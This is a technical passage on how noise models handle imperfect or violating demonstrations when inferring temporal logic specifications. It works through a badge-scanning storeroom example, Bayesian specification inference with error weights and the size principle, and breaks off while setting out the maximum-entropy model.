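# Noise models for imperfect demonstrations in temporal logic specification inference

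## Temporal rules, demonstrations and the ways a demonstration can break the rule

Temporal logic specification inference is the problem of recovering a rule from recorded attempts to follow it. Someone performs a task several times, and a program reads the recordings and returns a formula that states what must happen, what must never happen and in what order. This formula is a specification, which each recording either satisfies or violates. Engineers use specifications to verify a system before running it, monitor it afterwards and plan a robot's actions. Writing a specification takes training that many people who understand the task lack, but they can usually still demonstrate the task or judge whether an attempt is acceptable.

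People sometimes break the rule they are trying to demonstrate, and sensors sometimes record their actions incorrectly. Every inference program therefore needs a noise model, an assumption about how probable a violating recording is, or how heavily to penalize it, if a given formula is the true specification (the one the demonstrator had to follow). Some programs state this assumption as an equation. Others require the formula to fit every recording, which implicitly assumes that violations never happen.

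A more common way to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a numerical reward that the demonstrator appears to be maximising. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how this can fail. A robot on a grid must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. Using a reward learned from good demonstrations, the robot reached a charger safely, but when one charging tile was removed and the reward kept, the best-scoring path ran through the lava. The paper concedes that a different discount factor (the weight on later rewards) would have avoided this, but someone would have had to notice the problem and retune it. The specification "reach a charger and never touch lava" applies to the new grid unchanged. The paper also adds a rule that a robot that has stepped in water must dry off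 before it recharges. Whether the robot may recharge then depends on where it has been as well as where it is, and temporal logic can express rules of that kind.

### Traces and formulas

A demonstration, or trace, is a recorded sequence of states, sometimes with actions, from one attempt at the task. To connect traces with logic, a designer chooses a set of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. For a storeroom with a badge reader beside its door, three are enough: *scan* (a person scans a badge now), *enter* (a person crosses the threshold now) and *alarm* (an alarm is sounding now). Each position in a trace lists the propositions that are true there. The trace {}, {scan}, {enter} records someone who walked up, scanned and went in, while {}, {enter}, {scan} records someone who went in before scanning.

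Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for traces that never end. Demonstrations end, so work on them mostly uses a finite-trace version that De Giacomo and Vardi set out in 2013. The two versions share a syntax but differ at the last position of a finite trace, where "φ holds next" is false because there is no next position. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) calls this difference subtle but consequential.

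Write *w* for a trace of length ℓ, and *w*[i…] for the part of it from position i onwards. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, define the operators as follows, with ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

- A bare proposition holds of *w* if it is true at the first position.
- φ **U** ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if some position i between 1 and ℓ exists such that *w*[i…] satisfies ψ, and *w*[j…] satisfies φ for every j before i.
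- **F** φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates *true* **U** φ.
- **G** φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬**F**¬φ: at no position does φ fail.

The rule "no entry until the badge is scanned" is written ¬enter **U** scan. The formula holds on the trace {}, {scan}, {enter}, with i = 2, because nobody enters at position 1. It fails on {}, {enter}, {scan}, because the only scan is at position 3 and an entry comes before it. The weaker rule **F** scan, "scan at some point", holds on both traces.

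A person who walks past the door and neither scans nor enters satisfies neither formula. The first formula fails because "until" requires its second condition to hold eventually and its first to hold until then, as in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023). "Weak until" also accepts a trace that ends before the second condition holds, as in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), so the passer-by would satisfy the first formula under that operator. With the ordinary "until", any trace that satisfies ¬enter **U** scan also satisfies **F** scan, so the first formula is strictly more demanding.

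Operators can be nested, so **G**(request → **F** grant) means that a grant follows every request, however many there are. A few operators are enough to specify many everyday tasks. For *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) recorded people setting a dinner table. The task's true specification needs only the operators above: the demonstrator's wrists must always stay clear of the centrepiece, each required piece must eventually be in place, and the small plate may not go down until the large one has, nor the bowl until the small plate has. For quantities such as speed and distance, signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical thresholds and time bounds. It also provides a robustness margin, a signed number that measures how far a signal is from breaking the formula.

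### From demonstrations to a formula

In some data sets, a person or a second program has labeled each trace as accepted or rejected. Bathie and colleagues define the exact version of the learning problem as finding the smallest formula that every accepted trace satisfies and no rejected trace satisfies.

Often only accepted traces are available. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of crashing a car to record bad driving to explain why rejected traces can be costly to collect. With only accepted traces, fit is a poor guide, because the formula *true* fits any set of them. The learner needs some other reason to prefer a formula that excludes some traces.

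Probability supplies one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define specification inference from demonstrations in these terms: a teacher attempts to demonstrate an unknown specification in an environment with an element of chance, and the learner looks for the formula with the highest probability given the traces and the way the environment behaves. The calculation goes through Bayes' theorem. For a candidate formula φ and demonstrations D,

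P(φ | D) = P(φ) · P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) · P(D | φ′),

where the sum runs over all candidates φ′. The prior P(φ) is the probability that the designer gives the formula before seeing any data. The likelihood P(D | φ) is the probability of the observed demonstrations if φ is the true specification. The posterior P(φ | D) is the probability of the formula afterwards. If two candidates start level and the data are four times as probable under the first, the first ends with 80% and the second with 20%.

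The noise model enters through the likelihood. Shah and colleagues assume that demonstrations are independent, so the likelihood of the whole set is a product with one factor per trace. Requiring a perfect fit in effect sets the factor for any violating trace to zero. A single violation then makes the whole product zero and rules out the formula, whatever its prior probability and however many other traces satisfy it.

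### Why exact fitting fails

An exact learner may lose the true formula after one bad trace. Roy and Huang (2026) describe such a learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. It keeps a list of every formula, up to a size limit, that agrees with the labels so far, picks two that disagree about some trace, and asks a teacher to label that trace. Each answer deletes every formula inconsistent with it, so one wrong answer would delete the true formula. In tests with a simulated teacher on 36 target formulas, and with as many as 5.1 million candidates, the learner found every target when it compared all rivals. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed fewer than seven further labels on average.

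So few labels are enough because each one rules out many candidate formulas. The proof that the target formula is never ruled out assumes that the teacher always answers according to it. A single wrong answer eliminates the target permanently, because every later candidate must also agree with the wrong label. In the storeroom example, accepting one trace with an entry before the scan eliminates ¬enter **U** scan, even if five hundred error-free traces follow.

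The other outcome is a formula that fits the error. As long as no trace carries both labels, some formula separates the accepted traces from the rejected ones. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, sketch how to build one. For each pair of one accepted and one rejected trace, the construction writes a small formula describing how they differ at the first position where they do. It then joins these formulas with "and" across the rejected traces and with "or" across the accepted ones. The result classifies every trace as labeled, but Neider and Gavran call it overfitting. Their own algorithm looks for the smallest formula that makes no mistakes on the data. This guards against overfitting when the labels are right, but when one is wrong, the formula still has to fit it.

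Suppose the corridor light happened to flicker at the fourth position in the one storeroom trace with an early entry, and in no other trace. Then the rule "the person scans before entering, or the light flickers at position four" fits every trace. This rule is nonsense, but it has the same form as a sensible rule with an exception, which makes errors and exceptions hard to tell apart.

Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) measured how mislabelled traces affect exact learning in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*. They generated 148 labelled samples from common LTL patterns, each with between 12 and 1,000 traces, and ran Neider and Gavran's exact algorithm on them with a limit of 900 seconds per sample. It timed out on 36. After they randomly flipped the labels of up to 5% of the traces in each sample, it timed out on 124, and the average size of the formulas it returned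 rose from 3.76 to 5.96 distinct subformulas. A run that times out returns no formula, so the second average presumably covers only the 24 noisy samples on which the algorithm finished, and the formulas that would fit the others are probably longer still.

Those timings are from 2021, and exact learners have become much faster since. BOLT, which Bathie and colleagues released in 2025, was more than 100 times faster than the leading earlier CPU program on over 70% of their benchmarks. A faster search will time out less often on noisy data, but the search is still for a formula that agrees with every label, including the wrong ones.

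### Six sources of violation

Suppose an accepted trace shows a woman entering the storeroom and scanning her badge a few seconds later. At least six sequences of events could have produced this trace.

The demonstrator may have broken the rule, and the reviewer accepted the trace by mistake. The trace is then recorded accurately but labelled wrongly. In their 2022 overview, Gaglione and colleagues attribute wrong labels to noise in the measurements and to uncertainty about how to categorise an example. Random label flips, like those in the 2021 experiment, imitate only this source of error.

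Alternatively, she scanned first, as she should have, but the reader's clock is ten seconds fast, so the log puts the scan after the entry. In that case the reviewer was right to accept her, and the trace is false because of faulty recording. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) list sensor faults, measurement errors, communication delays and lost data among the causes of faulty recording. They criticise previous methods for dealing mainly with wrong labels and assuming that the traces themselves are intact. Because the error here is in the trace, changing its label to "rejected" would make the data agree with the strict rule but would treat a person who complied as an example of bad behaviour.

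A slip, or bad luck in execution, is a real violation that the demonstrator did not choose. For example, the people behind a demonstrator might push her over the threshold before the badge in her hand touches the reader. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allow for this kind of failure by placing the teacher in an environment where actions have uncertain effects, and assuming only that the teacher satisfies the specification with some average probability.

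Poor planning also leads to a real violation by someone who meant to comply, but the violation results from her earlier choices. She picked up two boxes before walking to the door, found that she could not reach her badge, and had to go in and put the boxes down before she could scan. If she had planned ahead, she would have put the badge in her free hand or carried one box. Poor planning can be hard to distinguish from bad luck. If the crowd gathers at the door every day at nine, for example, arriving at nine looks more like a planning mistake.

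A demonstrator may deliberately break a rule to satisfy another goal or norm. Suppose a worker who must scan before entering a room sees through the glass that a colleague has cut himself badly. She goes straight in to help and scans afterwards. She knows the scanning rule applies to her but judges that helping matters more. Her trace is good evidence of how she ranks the two demands, but it is misleading about whether the scanning rule exists.

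The last possibility is an unstated exception, where breaking the simple rule is correct under a condition that the candidate formula leaves out. In this case, an alarm was sounding, and the site's policy is that staff go in first and scan later during an alarm. She did not violate that policy, so the mistake is in the formula ¬enter **U** scan, which is not the true specification.

Whether an early entry counts as a trade-off or an exception depends on what the true specification contains. If the site amended its policy to let staff enter unscanned to help an injured person, the woman's entry would move from one category to the other, even though her reason and the trace would be the same.

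Exceptions are easy to express if somebody has anticipated them. The templates of Shah and colleagues attach a condition to each ordering rule, and the second step must wait for the first only if that condition holds. At the dinner table, the conditions encode which pieces the course being served requires. The same template yields the storeroom's exception rule when the condition is "no alarm at the start". But their learner is given the list of propositions in advance, along with the step that each condition governs. If *alarm* is not on the list, no formula in the search can include it, and the learner has to treat the alarm traces as noise.

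Mistaking one source for another would cause practical problems if the site used the learned formula to control the door lock. If the learner treats the alarm entries as slips, the door will stay locked in an emergency until someone finds a badge. If it treats the fast clock's error as an exception, the door will open to people without badges whenever some irrelevant condition recurs.

A demonstration can be inefficient without breaking the rule. Somebody who walks twice round the building before scanning and going in wastes time but still obeys the rule. Fahim and colleagues mention a line of work on such demonstrations, which satisfy the specification inefficiently, for example by taking a longer path than necessary. A learner that assumes efficient behaviour can still misinterpret them.

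### The storeroom data

A small invented data set makes it possible to compare noise models on equal terms. Twenty accepted traces show people entering the storeroom. Three formulas compete to explain them:

- the strict rule, ¬enter **U** scan: no entry until the badge is scanned;
- the loose rule, **F** scan: scan at some point;
- the exception rule, alarm ∨ (¬enter **U** scan): an alarm is sounding at the start, or the strict rule holds.

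In the exception rule, *alarm* has no temporal operator, so it refers only to the first position in the trace. The exception does not apply if the alarm begins later.

Seventeen of the twenty people scanned before entering, with no alarm sounding. The other three scanned after entering, and only their traces contain an alarm, which sounded from the start. Ten more traces, labelled as rejected, show people who scanned after entering when no alarm was sounding.

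| Traces | Number | Label | Strict rule | Loose rule | Exception rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, scan before entry | 17 | accepted | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Alarm at the start, scan after entry | 3 | accepted | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| No alarm, scan after entry | 10 | rejected | violated | satisfied | violated |

Only methods that need negative examples use the ten rejected traces. The rest work from the twenty accepted ones.

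Some methods also need each formula's random satisfaction rate, the probability that uniformly random actions would satisfy it. In the example, random actions satisfy the strict rule 10% of the time and the loose rule 50%. The rate for the exception rule depends on how often an alarm is sounding at the start. It cannot be lower than 10%, because every trace that satisfies the strict rule also satisfies the exception rule.

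## A fixed probability of error: Bayesian specification inference

The easiest way to stop one bad trace from eliminating the true formula is to replace the zero in the likelihood with a small positive number. A violation then lowers a formula's posterior probability without ruling it out, and enough satisfying traces can offset this. Shah, Kamath and colleagues built such a learner in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) and called the number ε. The dinner-table recordings come from this project. The supervised version, which can also use rejected traces, appeared in its final form in 2023.

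### The candidate formulas

LTL has far too many formulas to search, so Shah and colleagues consider only those that join clauses of three forms with "and":

- A global clause, **G** τ, requires the proposition τ to hold throughout. At the dinner table, τ is "both wrists are clear of the centrepiece".
- An eventual clause, π → **F** ω, requires someone to complete the subtask ω at some point, provided that the condition π holds at the start. If the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon must end up on the table.
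- An ordering clause, π₁ → (¬ω₂ **U** ω₁), forbids completing the second subtask before the first, provided that the condition for the first holds at the start.

The designer supplies a set T of propositions that might have to hold throughout and a set Ω of subtasks. The learner only chooses which clauses to include. For the dinner table, T has one member and Ω has eight, one for each piece of tableware. The true specification has twelve clauses: one global, eight eventual and three ordering. The third ordering clause, which puts the large plate before the bowl, follows from the other two, but the method lists every implied pair.

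The prior includes each possible global and eventual clause with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues offer three random procedures for generating the ordering clauses. The first puts all the subtasks in a single sequence. The second shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence into separate chains, with a 0.3 chance of a cut after each subtask, and imposes no order between chains. The third builds a forest, in which several subtasks may have to follow the same earlier one but can occur in any order among themselves.

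There are too many combinations of clauses to score them all, so the program samples formulas instead. It repeatedly proposes a new formula and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how its posterior probability compares with that of the current formula. A formula's estimated posterior probability is its share of the samples. Each run drew 10,000 samples.

### The same small chance for every trace

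The simpler of the two likelihoods ignores everything about a formula except whether the trace satisfies it:

P(trace | φ) = 1 − ε if the trace satisfies φ, and ε if it does not.

Shah and colleagues call this the complexity-independent likelihood. For *n* independent traces, *k* of which violate the formula, the likelihood of the set is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ εᵏ.

Three of the twenty accepted storeroom traces violate the strict rule, ¬enter **U** scan, so with ε = 0.05 its likelihood is 0.95¹⁷ × 0.05³. All twenty satisfy the loose rule, **F** scan, so its likelihood is 0.95²⁰. Each violation lowers the strict rule's likelihood by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so three of them make the data 19³ = 6,859 times as probable under the loose rule. The natural logarithm of such a ratio is measured in nats, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The loose rule leads by 3 ln 19, or about 8.8 nats.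 If the two rules had equal prior probability, the strict rule's posterior probability would be about 0.015%.

That is only slightly better than zero. To prefer the strict rule after seeing the data, the designer would need to have thought it almost 7,000 times as probable as the loose rule beforehand. The loose rule, the exception rule and the empty formula *true* all have the same likelihood, because all twenty traces satisfy each of them. For any ε below one half, ranking formulas by this likelihood is the same as ranking them by how few traces they misclassify. The value of ε only determines how much prior probability one misclassified trace can outweigh.

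The equation assumes that every trace has the same chance of containing an error, whatever the situation, and that errors in different traces are independent. Under these assumptions, errors have no cause that the learner could find. The storeroom data look quite different. An alarm sounded in exactly the three traces with an early entry, and if three errors fell at random among twenty traces, they would have a 1 in 1,140 chance of landing on those three. The strict rule would still get the same score if the alarm had sounded in three other traces, because the equation uses only the number of violations.

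Some sources of violation fit this assumption better than others. An occasional fumble with a badge nearly fits. A fast clock does not, because it would corrupt every trace the reader logged until somebody reset it. Poor planning does not fit either, because it is more likely when people are carrying boxes.

### The size principle

With accepted traces alone, the complexity-independent likelihood does not favor a demanding formula over an undemanding one. The second likelihood favors the demanding formula through what the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum described in 2000 as the size principle. Suppose someone draws twenty whole numbers between 1 and 100, and all of them are even. The draws fit both "any number" and "any even number", but each draw is twice as probable if the person is choosing only from the even numbers. All twenty draws together are therefore about a million times as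 probable under the narrower hypothesis.

To apply this to formulas, a learner needs to know how many traces each formula allows. That depends on the environment and the demonstrator, which Shah and colleagues assume they do not know, so they use the number of clauses as a proxy. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ possible patterns of true and false clauses, and only one of these makes the whole formula true. If every pattern is equally likely, a random trace satisfies the formula with probability 1/2ᴺ. The complexity-based likelihood therefore gives a trace the weight

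- 2ᴺ if it satisfies the formula, and
- ε if it does not.

Each additional clause doubles the weight of every trace that still satisfies the formula. Ten such traces multiply the likelihood by 1,024, so a clause that no demonstration violates will soon enter the formula even if its prior probability is low. Shah and colleagues note that this weighting agrees with the maximum-entropy score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues if demonstrators almost always succeed and random behaviour has a 50% chance of satisfying each clause.

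Random actions rarely satisfy a clause with probability 1/2, and the number of clauses depends on how someone writes the formula. In the storeroom, the strict rule and the loose rule have one clause each, although random actions satisfy the strict rule 10% of the time and the loose rule 50%. With ε = 0.05, the loose rule scores 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, and the strict rule scores 17 ln 2 + 3 ln 0.05, or 2.8. The strict rule can also be written as **F** scan ∧ (¬enter **U** scan), which means the same thing because "until" already requires a scan. The redundant clause gives each satisfying trace a weight of 4 instead of 2, which raises the strict rule's score to 14.6 nats and moves it from 11 nats below the loose rule to 0.7 above.

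This is a practical risk because the template samples eventual and ordering clauses separately and often includes both for the same subtask.

### Rejected traces

In the supervised version, each trace has a label. Shah and colleagues repeat the counting argument for traces labelled unacceptable. Of the 2ᴺ patterns of clause values, all but one make the formula false, so a random trace violates the formula with probability (2ᴺ − 1)/2ᴺ. A trace labelled unacceptable therefore has weight 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1) if it violates the formula and ε if it satisfies it.

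The first weight is 2 for a formula with one clause, 1.33 for two clauses and 1.0002 for the twelve clauses of the dinner table. A formula with many clauses gains almost no weight for excluding a rejected trace, because it excludes nearly every trace. Rejected traces matter mainly when a formula wrongly allows them. The complexity-independent version uses 1 − ε if the formula excludes the rejected trace and ε if it does not.

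Adding the ten rejected storeroom traces changes the result under the complexity-independent likelihood. The loose rule wrongly allows all ten, while the strict rule still makes only its three mistakes. With ε = 0.05, the strict rule now leads the loose rule by 7 ln 19, or 20.6 nats. The exception rule makes no mistakes and leads the strict rule by 8.8 nats, if the designer has listed *alarm* as a condition the learner may use.

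### A published setting that cannot be a probability

Shah and colleagues set ε with a formula and kept it for all their tests:

ε = 4 × log 2 × (|T| + |Ω| + 0.5|Ω|(|Ω| − 1)).

They explain that one violating demonstration should cancel the contribution of four satisfying ones. The expression in brackets is the largest number of clauses a formula could have: one for each global proposition, one for each subtask and one for each pair of subtasks. For the dinner table it is 1 + 8 + 28 = 37, which makes ε about 102.6.

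A probability cannot be 102.6, and 1 − ε would be −101.6. The complexity-based likelihood needs only relative weights, so a value of ε above 1 is possible there, but the result is absurd. A trace that violates the formula would have weight 102.6, while a trace that satisfies it has weight 2ᴺ, where N is the number of clauses. With six clauses or fewer, 2ᴺ is at most 64, so violating the formula would count as better evidence for it than satisfying it.

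The value of ε makes sense as a penalty on the logarithmic scale. A trace that satisfies all 37 clauses adds 37 ln 2, or about 25.6 nats, so four such traces add 102.6. If a violation subtracts ε nats, it cancels exactly four satisfying traces, as Shah and colleagues intended. A violating trace then has a weight of e⁻¹⁰²·⁶, or 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

Yet their printed equations put ε where a weight would go. On the poster for the 2018 paper, Shah and colleagues wrote the ratio of a violating trace's probability to a satisfying one's as ε/2ᴺ, which makes sense only if ε is small. For the complexity-independent likelihood, the poster gives the opposite ratio, satisfying to violating, and calls it M, "a large number". A program that works with logarithms might well use a large number as the penalty, and the paper may then have printed that number under the wrong definition, but this is a guess.

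Even as a log penalty, the setting is much harsher for most formulas than one violation cancelling four satisfying traces. That ratio applies only to a formula with all 37 clauses. For the true twelve-clause specification, a satisfying trace adds 8.3 nats, so one violation cancels about twelve of them. The penalty also grows with the number of propositions that the designer lists. In a simulated task with five threats and four waypoints, it is 41.6 nats, less than half the figure for the dinner table, although nobody supposes that errors are more informative in the dinner-table task.

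### Tests with obedient agents

In the simulated task, an agent had to visit waypoints on a flat map while avoiding threats. A waypoint inside a threat's danger zone counted as inaccessible. Shah and colleagues tested three true specifications: four waypoints in a fixed order, five waypoints with three in a fixed order, and five in any order. They measured success by overlap, which is the number of clauses shared by the learned and true formulas divided by the number that appeared in either.

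The complexity-based likelihood did better on the fixed-order task. The complexity-independent one gave much of the posterior probability to simple formulas that all the demonstrations satisfied but that captured little of the task. With enough demonstrations, the chain prior recovered the fixed order exactly, but the forest prior had not after 30. On the partly ordered task, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors after ten demonstrations. On the unordered task, it ranked first under both.

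These tests support the size principle but provide little evidence about noise. Shah and colleagues programmed the agents to follow the true specification, so no demonstration broke it. The penalty helped eliminate wrong formulas, and a harsher penalty could only have eliminated them faster. These experiments could not test whether the true formula would have survived a few errors in the demonstrations.

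### Fork before spoon

The dinner-table recordings are a better test because people gave the demonstrations. Six participants set the table 71 times in four configurations while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. With the chain prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable, while the formulas learned with the forest prior contained extra ordering constraints. When Shah and colleagues used all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra clause, which required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Four demonstrations violated this clause.

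Nobody had told the participants to place the fork first, but most of them seem to have done so. The count of 67 also includes any setting that needed no fork, since the clause then holds automatically. The learner inferred a rule from this habit and treated the four people who departed from it as mistaken.

Whether the published likelihood should produce that result depends on how one reads ε. If all 71 demonstrations satisfy the true formula, which has twelve clauses, then adding the fork clause doubles the weight of the 67 traces that also satisfy that clause, for a gain of 67 ln 2, or 46.4 nats. The other four traces violate the fork clause, so the weight of each falls from 2¹² = 4,096 to the weight of a violation.

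| Weight of a violating trace | Gain from 67 traces | Loss from 4 traces | Net score of the fork clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102.6 (ε as printed) | 46.4 | 14.7 | +31.7 |
| e⁻¹⁰²·⁶ (ε as a log penalty) | 46.4 | 443.6 | −397.2 |
| 0.05 (for comparison) | 46.4 | 45.3 | +1.2 |

Read literally, the equation favours the fork clause by about 32 nats, which matches the result, but reading it as a log penalty puts the clause almost 400 nats behind. Under that reading, a single violation would outweigh 160 demonstrations that put the fork first, so one departure among the 71 would have been enough to exclude the clause.

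The prior does not resolve the conflict. Under the published procedure and settings, the forest prior makes the formula with the fork clause one tenth as probable as the true formula, and the chain prior makes it about 0.4 times as probable. Both differences are too small to overcome a deficit of 400 nats. On the poster, however, Shah and colleagues attribute the forest prior's behaviour to a bias towards longer chains of tasks.

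Sampling error is another possible cause. Under the forest prior there are about 2.4 billion combinations of clauses for this task, and a run of 10,000 samples can miss the best one. Sampling error might also explain why the two priors gave different results. The likelihood is the same for both, so if the fork clause had a lead of 32 nats, it should have dominated under the chain prior too, and the true formula should hardly have appeared there. The paper reports the extra clause and the four exceptions but not the scores of the two formulas, so it does not establish which explanation is right.

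The last row of the table is perhaps more useful for anyone using the method. With an ordinary small weight of 0.05, the two formulas have nearly equal likelihoods. The fork clause has the higher likelihood when the weight is above about 0.037 and the lower likelihood below that. The designer cannot learn from observing the participants which side of 0.037 to choose, but the choice determines whether a robot trained on these recordings would refuse to put the spoon down first.

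### Asking the teacher

The inferred formula can include a demonstrator's habit even when nobody makes a mistake. The size principle treats demonstrations as random draws from everything the rule allows, but people tend to do a task the same way each time. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, measured this effect in simulation and tested a remedy in which the robot performs the task and asks a teacher whether the attempt was acceptable.

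Their learner starts with two demonstrations. It then looks for an execution that has close to a 50% chance of being acceptable under the current posterior, performs it and updates on the answer. For example, if formulas with half the posterior probability require the plate before the bowl, the robot puts down only the bowl. An answer of "acceptable" counts against those formulas. The update uses the complexity-based likelihood, with ε for any label that a formula gets wrong.

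Shah and colleagues compared this with learning from the same number of traces when all of them were demonstrations. They ran 200 simulations for each number of queries from one to six, with a new true formula each time. The two methods produced similarly concentrated posteriors, but the posterior of the learner that asked queries was closer to the true formula, and its advantage grew with the number of traces. Learning from demonstrations alone often put high probability on the wrong formula. They suggest that several identical demonstrations push the model towards an over-constrained formula that they all satisfy. Noise did not cause these errors, because every demonstration in the simulations obeyed the true specification.

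In the user study, 27 people taught a robot to set a table, 15 in person and 12 by remote control. None of the robot's final test runs produced a wrong setting. Of the 21 people who taught a task with a fixed order for three pieces, 14 ended with the true formula ranked first. Of the six who taught a second task, in which the knife and fork were optional and the small plate was prohibited, two did.

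A robot could have settled the matter of the fork by putting the spoon down first and seeing whether anyone objected. Asking questions like this helps less with errors. Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's demonstrations are all acceptable and that the teacher's judgements are perfect. The weight ε stops a mistaken answer from eliminating the true formula, but the simulations contained no mistaken answers, so they do not show how many the learner could tolerate.

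### Expert labels in air-combat exercises

Shah and colleagues also tested the supervised version on a task whose true formula was unknown. They simulated 24 air-combat training exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft and a varying number of enemy forces. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had met three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying an assigned target within a time window, and keeping friendly losses to no more than 25%. The learner had to predict those judgements from propositions such as "half the enemy aircraft are down".

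The team trained on 18 exercises, tested on the other six and rotated until every exercise had been in a test set. With the chain prior, the learned formulas had F1 scores of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives, where 1 means perfect classification. A transformer scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.83, and recurrent networks scored near 0.5.

The comparison changed when the training data contained only successful missions. The transformer classified every mission as a success and so detected none of the failures, while the formulas detected 63%, 100% and 63% of them on the three objectives. The formulas could do this because the size principle favors formulas that exclude things that never happened in a successful mission. The same preference lowered the formula's F1 score on the first objective to 0.44, below the 0.50 that the transformer got by classifying every mission as a success.

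The learner reproduced the fork-and-spoon problem when trained on all 24 exercises. One objective concerns only friendly losses, but the formula learned for it also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and the strike aircraft to release their weapons. Shah and colleagues attribute these extra clauses to how often the events accompanied success. A mission that kept its losses low without releasing a weapon would meet the objective but violate the formula.

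### Separate error rates for two sets of traces

Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, adapted the complexity-independent likelihood to a related problem. Given two sets of plans, A and B, their program BayesLTL looks for formulas that the plans in A satisfy and the plans in B violate. Each set has its own error parameter:

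- a trace in A contributes 1 − α if it satisfies the formula and α if it does not;
- a trace in B contributes 1 − β if it violates the formula and β if it does not.

Separate parameters allow for asymmetric errors. If a site's reviewers often accept bad entries but rarely reject good ones, α should be larger than β. Kim and colleagues, however, set both parameters to 0.01 in their tests. Misclassifying a trace then lowers the log-likelihood by ln 99, or 4.6 nats, whichever set the trace is in. An extra clause multiplies the prior by 0.7, which lowers the log-prior by only 0.36 nats, so fitting one more trace can outweigh the penalty for a dozen extra clauses.

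Their tests included noise, unlike those with obedient agents. They generated twenty traces for each set from standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and routing vehicles, so that a known formula separated the two sets perfectly. They then swapped a share of the traces between the sets, ran the program on the noisy data and checked its formulas against the original data. With 25% of the traces swapped, the formulas still classified more than 90% of the original traces correctly on average. Accuracy fell sharply once the share passed 40%, which is unsurprising because swapping 50% would leave no information about which set was which.

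A program that assumes an error rate of 1% can cope with an actual rate of 25% because the likelihood ranks formulas by how many traces they misclassify, and the true formula can misclassify the fewest even when that number is large. Each formula was also a conjunction of clauses from a single template, such as "eventually" or "always", which left little room to fit the swapped traces one by one. Kim and colleagues report that their results held up under various parameter settings.

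Neider and Gavran's exact algorithm returned nothing in any test with 10% or more of the traces swapped. Slowness caused some of these failures, since even on undamaged data the algorithm exceeded the five-minute limit on 202 of 360 problems.

Random swaps match the likelihood's assumption that errors are independent and have no cause, so the tests show how BayesLTL performs when its noise model is correct. If all the swapped plans had passed through the same waypoint, a formula that mentioned the waypoint could have fitted them and received a higher likelihood as a result.

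Kim and colleagues found a different kind of misfit in their own air-combat test, where the correct rule was missing from the candidate formulas. An expert had sorted 24 simulated missions into 16 that achieved air superiority and 8 that did not. BayesLTL returned ten formulas, each with an accuracy of 0.96, which corresponds to 23 of the 24 missions. One formula required friendly losses to stay below 25% and the strike aircraft to remain unhit. The likelihood treated the remaining mission as an error with a probability of 1%, but the expert had not made a mistake. After talking to the expert, Kim and colleagues found that the perfect formula needed clauses from more than one template, which their program could not combine.

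## Estimating the success rate and comparing it with chance: the maximum-entropy model

A designer who fixes ε decides, before seeing any demonstrations, how often demonstrators fail. In the dinner-table example, that choice determined whether the learner would turn a habit into a rule. In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published a model that doesn't need a failure rate fixed in advance. For each candidate formula, it uses the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula and the formula's random satisfaction rate. A formula scores well if demonstrators satisfy it much more often than random actions would. The closest earlier method, by Kasenberg and Scheutz, also compares demonstrators with random behaviour, but it counts violations instead of computing a likelihood.

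### From a success rate to a distribution over traces

The model starts only from the demonstrator's average probability *p* of satisfying the formula φ. This leaves most of her behaviour open. Someone who scans before entering 85% of the time might walk the same path every day or a different one each time, and she might fail in one way or in many. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore use the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the least committed distribution that matches a known average. Since the demonstrator cannot change how the environment responds to her actions, this means keeping her behaviour as close as possible to random while raising the success rate to *p*.

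Write R(*w*) for the probability of producing the trace *w* by choosing every action uniformly at random. Adding up R(*w*) over all the traces that satisfy φ gives the random satisfaction rate, *q*. The maximum-entropy distribution multiplies the probability of every satisfying trace by the same constant *c*, then divides everything by a constant Z so that the total is 1:

P(*w* | φ) = *c* · R(*w*) / Z if *w* satisfies φ, and R(*w*) / Z if it does not.

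Two conditions determine the constants. The satisfying traces must have a total probability of *p*, so *cq*/Z = *p*. The violating traces must have the rest, so (1 − *q*)/Z = 1 − *p*. Solving for *c* and Z gives

- P(*w* | φ) = R(*w*) · *p*/*q* if *w* satisfies φ, and
- P(*w* | φ) = R(*w*) · (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not.

For the strict storeroom rule, ¬enter **U** scan, *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.1. Each satisfying trace is therefore 8.5 times as probable as under random actions, and each violating trace is one sixth as probable.

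### The score

Suppose that *k* of *n* independent traces satisfy φ. The log-likelihood of the whole set is

Σ ln R(*w*) + *k* ln(*p*/*q*) + (*n* − *k*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

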